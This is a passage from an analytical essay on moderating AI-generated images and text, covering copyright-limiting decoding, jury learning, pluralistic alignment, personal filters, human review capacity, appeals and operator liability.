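where *N* is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on and ε measures how much one item can matter. With ε at 5 and 20,000 works, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of about three in a billion. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody can check this, including the user. He also considers it hopeless to assemble a large enough data set of this kind to train a major generator from scratch.

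More practical versions exist for text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) runs a large language model beside a small one trained only on openly licensed text, and limits how far the combined output can move from the small model's. This closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, and for one pair took 1.1 times as long as running the large model alone. Its main version limits an average measure of divergence, which gives a weaker bound on any particular copy than the inequality above.

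### Letting viewers choose

An operator can also stop looking for one verdict that suits everybody. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learns to predict how each person in a set of raters would judge a new item. The operator allocates seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The program fills the seats with simulated raters of each kind and averages their predicted verdicts. It repeats this with many different juries and takes the median of the averages.

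Suppose 70% of women and 40% of men find a picture suggestive, and the threshold for forbidding it is 50%. In a jury with equal numbers of men and women, an average of 55% would find it suggestive, so it would be forbidden. In a jury of three women and nine men, the average would be 47.5%, so it would be permitted. When Gordon and colleagues had practitioners compose their own juries, the results differed from the ordinary classifier's on 14% of items.

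Jury learning makes the choice of viewers explicit, so people can argue about it. But the jurors' verdicts are predicted, so a guarantee about them would cover real viewers only as far as the predictions are accurate. Allocating seats by demographic group would probably change few verdicts on generated images, since Rastogi and colleagues found nearly as much disagreement within groups as between them. Predicting individual raters preserves more of that disagreement.

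Other researchers have trained the generator itself on different people's judgments. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. They trained seven models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The difference is small, and another AI model did the scoring.

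How the researchers handled disagreement between raters made a bigger difference. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for answers on which all raters agreed. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so using only unanimous ones discarded most of the data, which may explain the poor result. Lack of data is less likely to explain the majority-vote result, because averaging the ratings also left one label per answer but reduced toxicity by 0.229. Majority voting seems to have discarded useful information about how strongly people objected.

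A platform can let each viewer decide what to filter for themselves. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a setting on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, that hides AI-generated work from search results, and Pinterest's plans for a "see fewer" option in categories such as beauty and art. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) presents a browser extension that alters only the parts of a post that a particular user finds distressing. In one example, pictures of food set off cravings in a man recovering from binge-eating disorder. No general policy would ban pictures of food, but a personal setting can help him without affecting anyone else.

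Filtering for a single viewer removes the problem of disagreement between viewers, but it is hard to get enough examples from one person. Under the rule for choosing a threshold from calibration data, an average miss rate of 2% requires at least 49 images that this viewer objects to, and a filter strict enough to block all of them. Few people would agree to look at that many upsetting images. A 10% miss rate would require only nine. The operator could ask for fewer still by starting from the reactions of similar users, but the guarantee for this viewer would then depend on how similar those users are.

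Personal settings also don't protect the people in a picture. If someone alters a woman's photograph to remove her clothes, it doesn't help her if the platform hides the result only from viewers who dislike such pictures. Her objection doesn't depend on how many viewers find the picture sexual, so the operator needs a rule that applies regardless of viewers' settings.

### Review, reasons and appeal

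The last option is to leave the category as it is and make promises about how the operator applies it. A filter can block images with high scores, release those with low scores and send the rest to human reviewers. Grok produced about 490,000 images a day during the nine days that The New York Times examined. If a filter had sent 5% of them to a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each, the work would have taken about 200 hours a day, or 34 people reviewing for six hours each. Panels of five would have needed 170 people, which a large company could afford. Measuring each image's viewer share to within five percentage points would have meant asking 385 viewers about each one, which would have needed about 13,000 people.

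Review has other drawbacks. A user who expects a picture within seconds may have to wait much longer, and strangers will look at pictures that the user meant to keep private. Review also catches a mistake only if the filter's score is uncertain enough to send the picture to a reviewer. If a filter gives a landscape with a hidden slur a score of 0.01, the picture goes to the user without review.

The European Commission's figures imply that appeals already lead to about 68,000 reversals a day across all platforms. Some of these reversals may not correct an error. Suppose that 60% of viewers object to a picture and a panel of five has voted to block it. A second random panel would vote to release it about 32% of the time, although neither the picture nor the rule has changed. For appeals to settle borderline cases consistently, an operator needs larger panels on appeal, or a rule that only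 a clear majority can overturn the first decision.

Appeals by blocked users also correct only false positives, because users don't appeal when they get the picture they asked for. Viewers and people who appear in released pictures need their own way to complain, with a quick response. A promise to review every appeal within a day would have been much more useful to the user who posted the breast-cancer poster than a promise with no deadline, and anyone with the records could check whether the company met the deadline.

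Published reasons make an appeal easier to argue. "Your image violates our policy on sexual content" gives the user almost nothing to dispute. The operator could instead state that four of five reviewers, who saw the picture without its prompt, found it suggestive, and that the policy requires three to find a violation. The user could then object that the reviewers needed the prompt, or that the panel was too small.

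An operator can also promise to pay when something goes wrong. Cohen suggests that the company behind a generator should cover a user's copyright liability if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can check this by examining the data, without working out what the user intended. A company could make a similar promise to anyone whose uploaded photograph its generator turns into a nude. Its records could show what the user uploaded and what the generator returned, and people would seldom disagree about whether the result was a nude.
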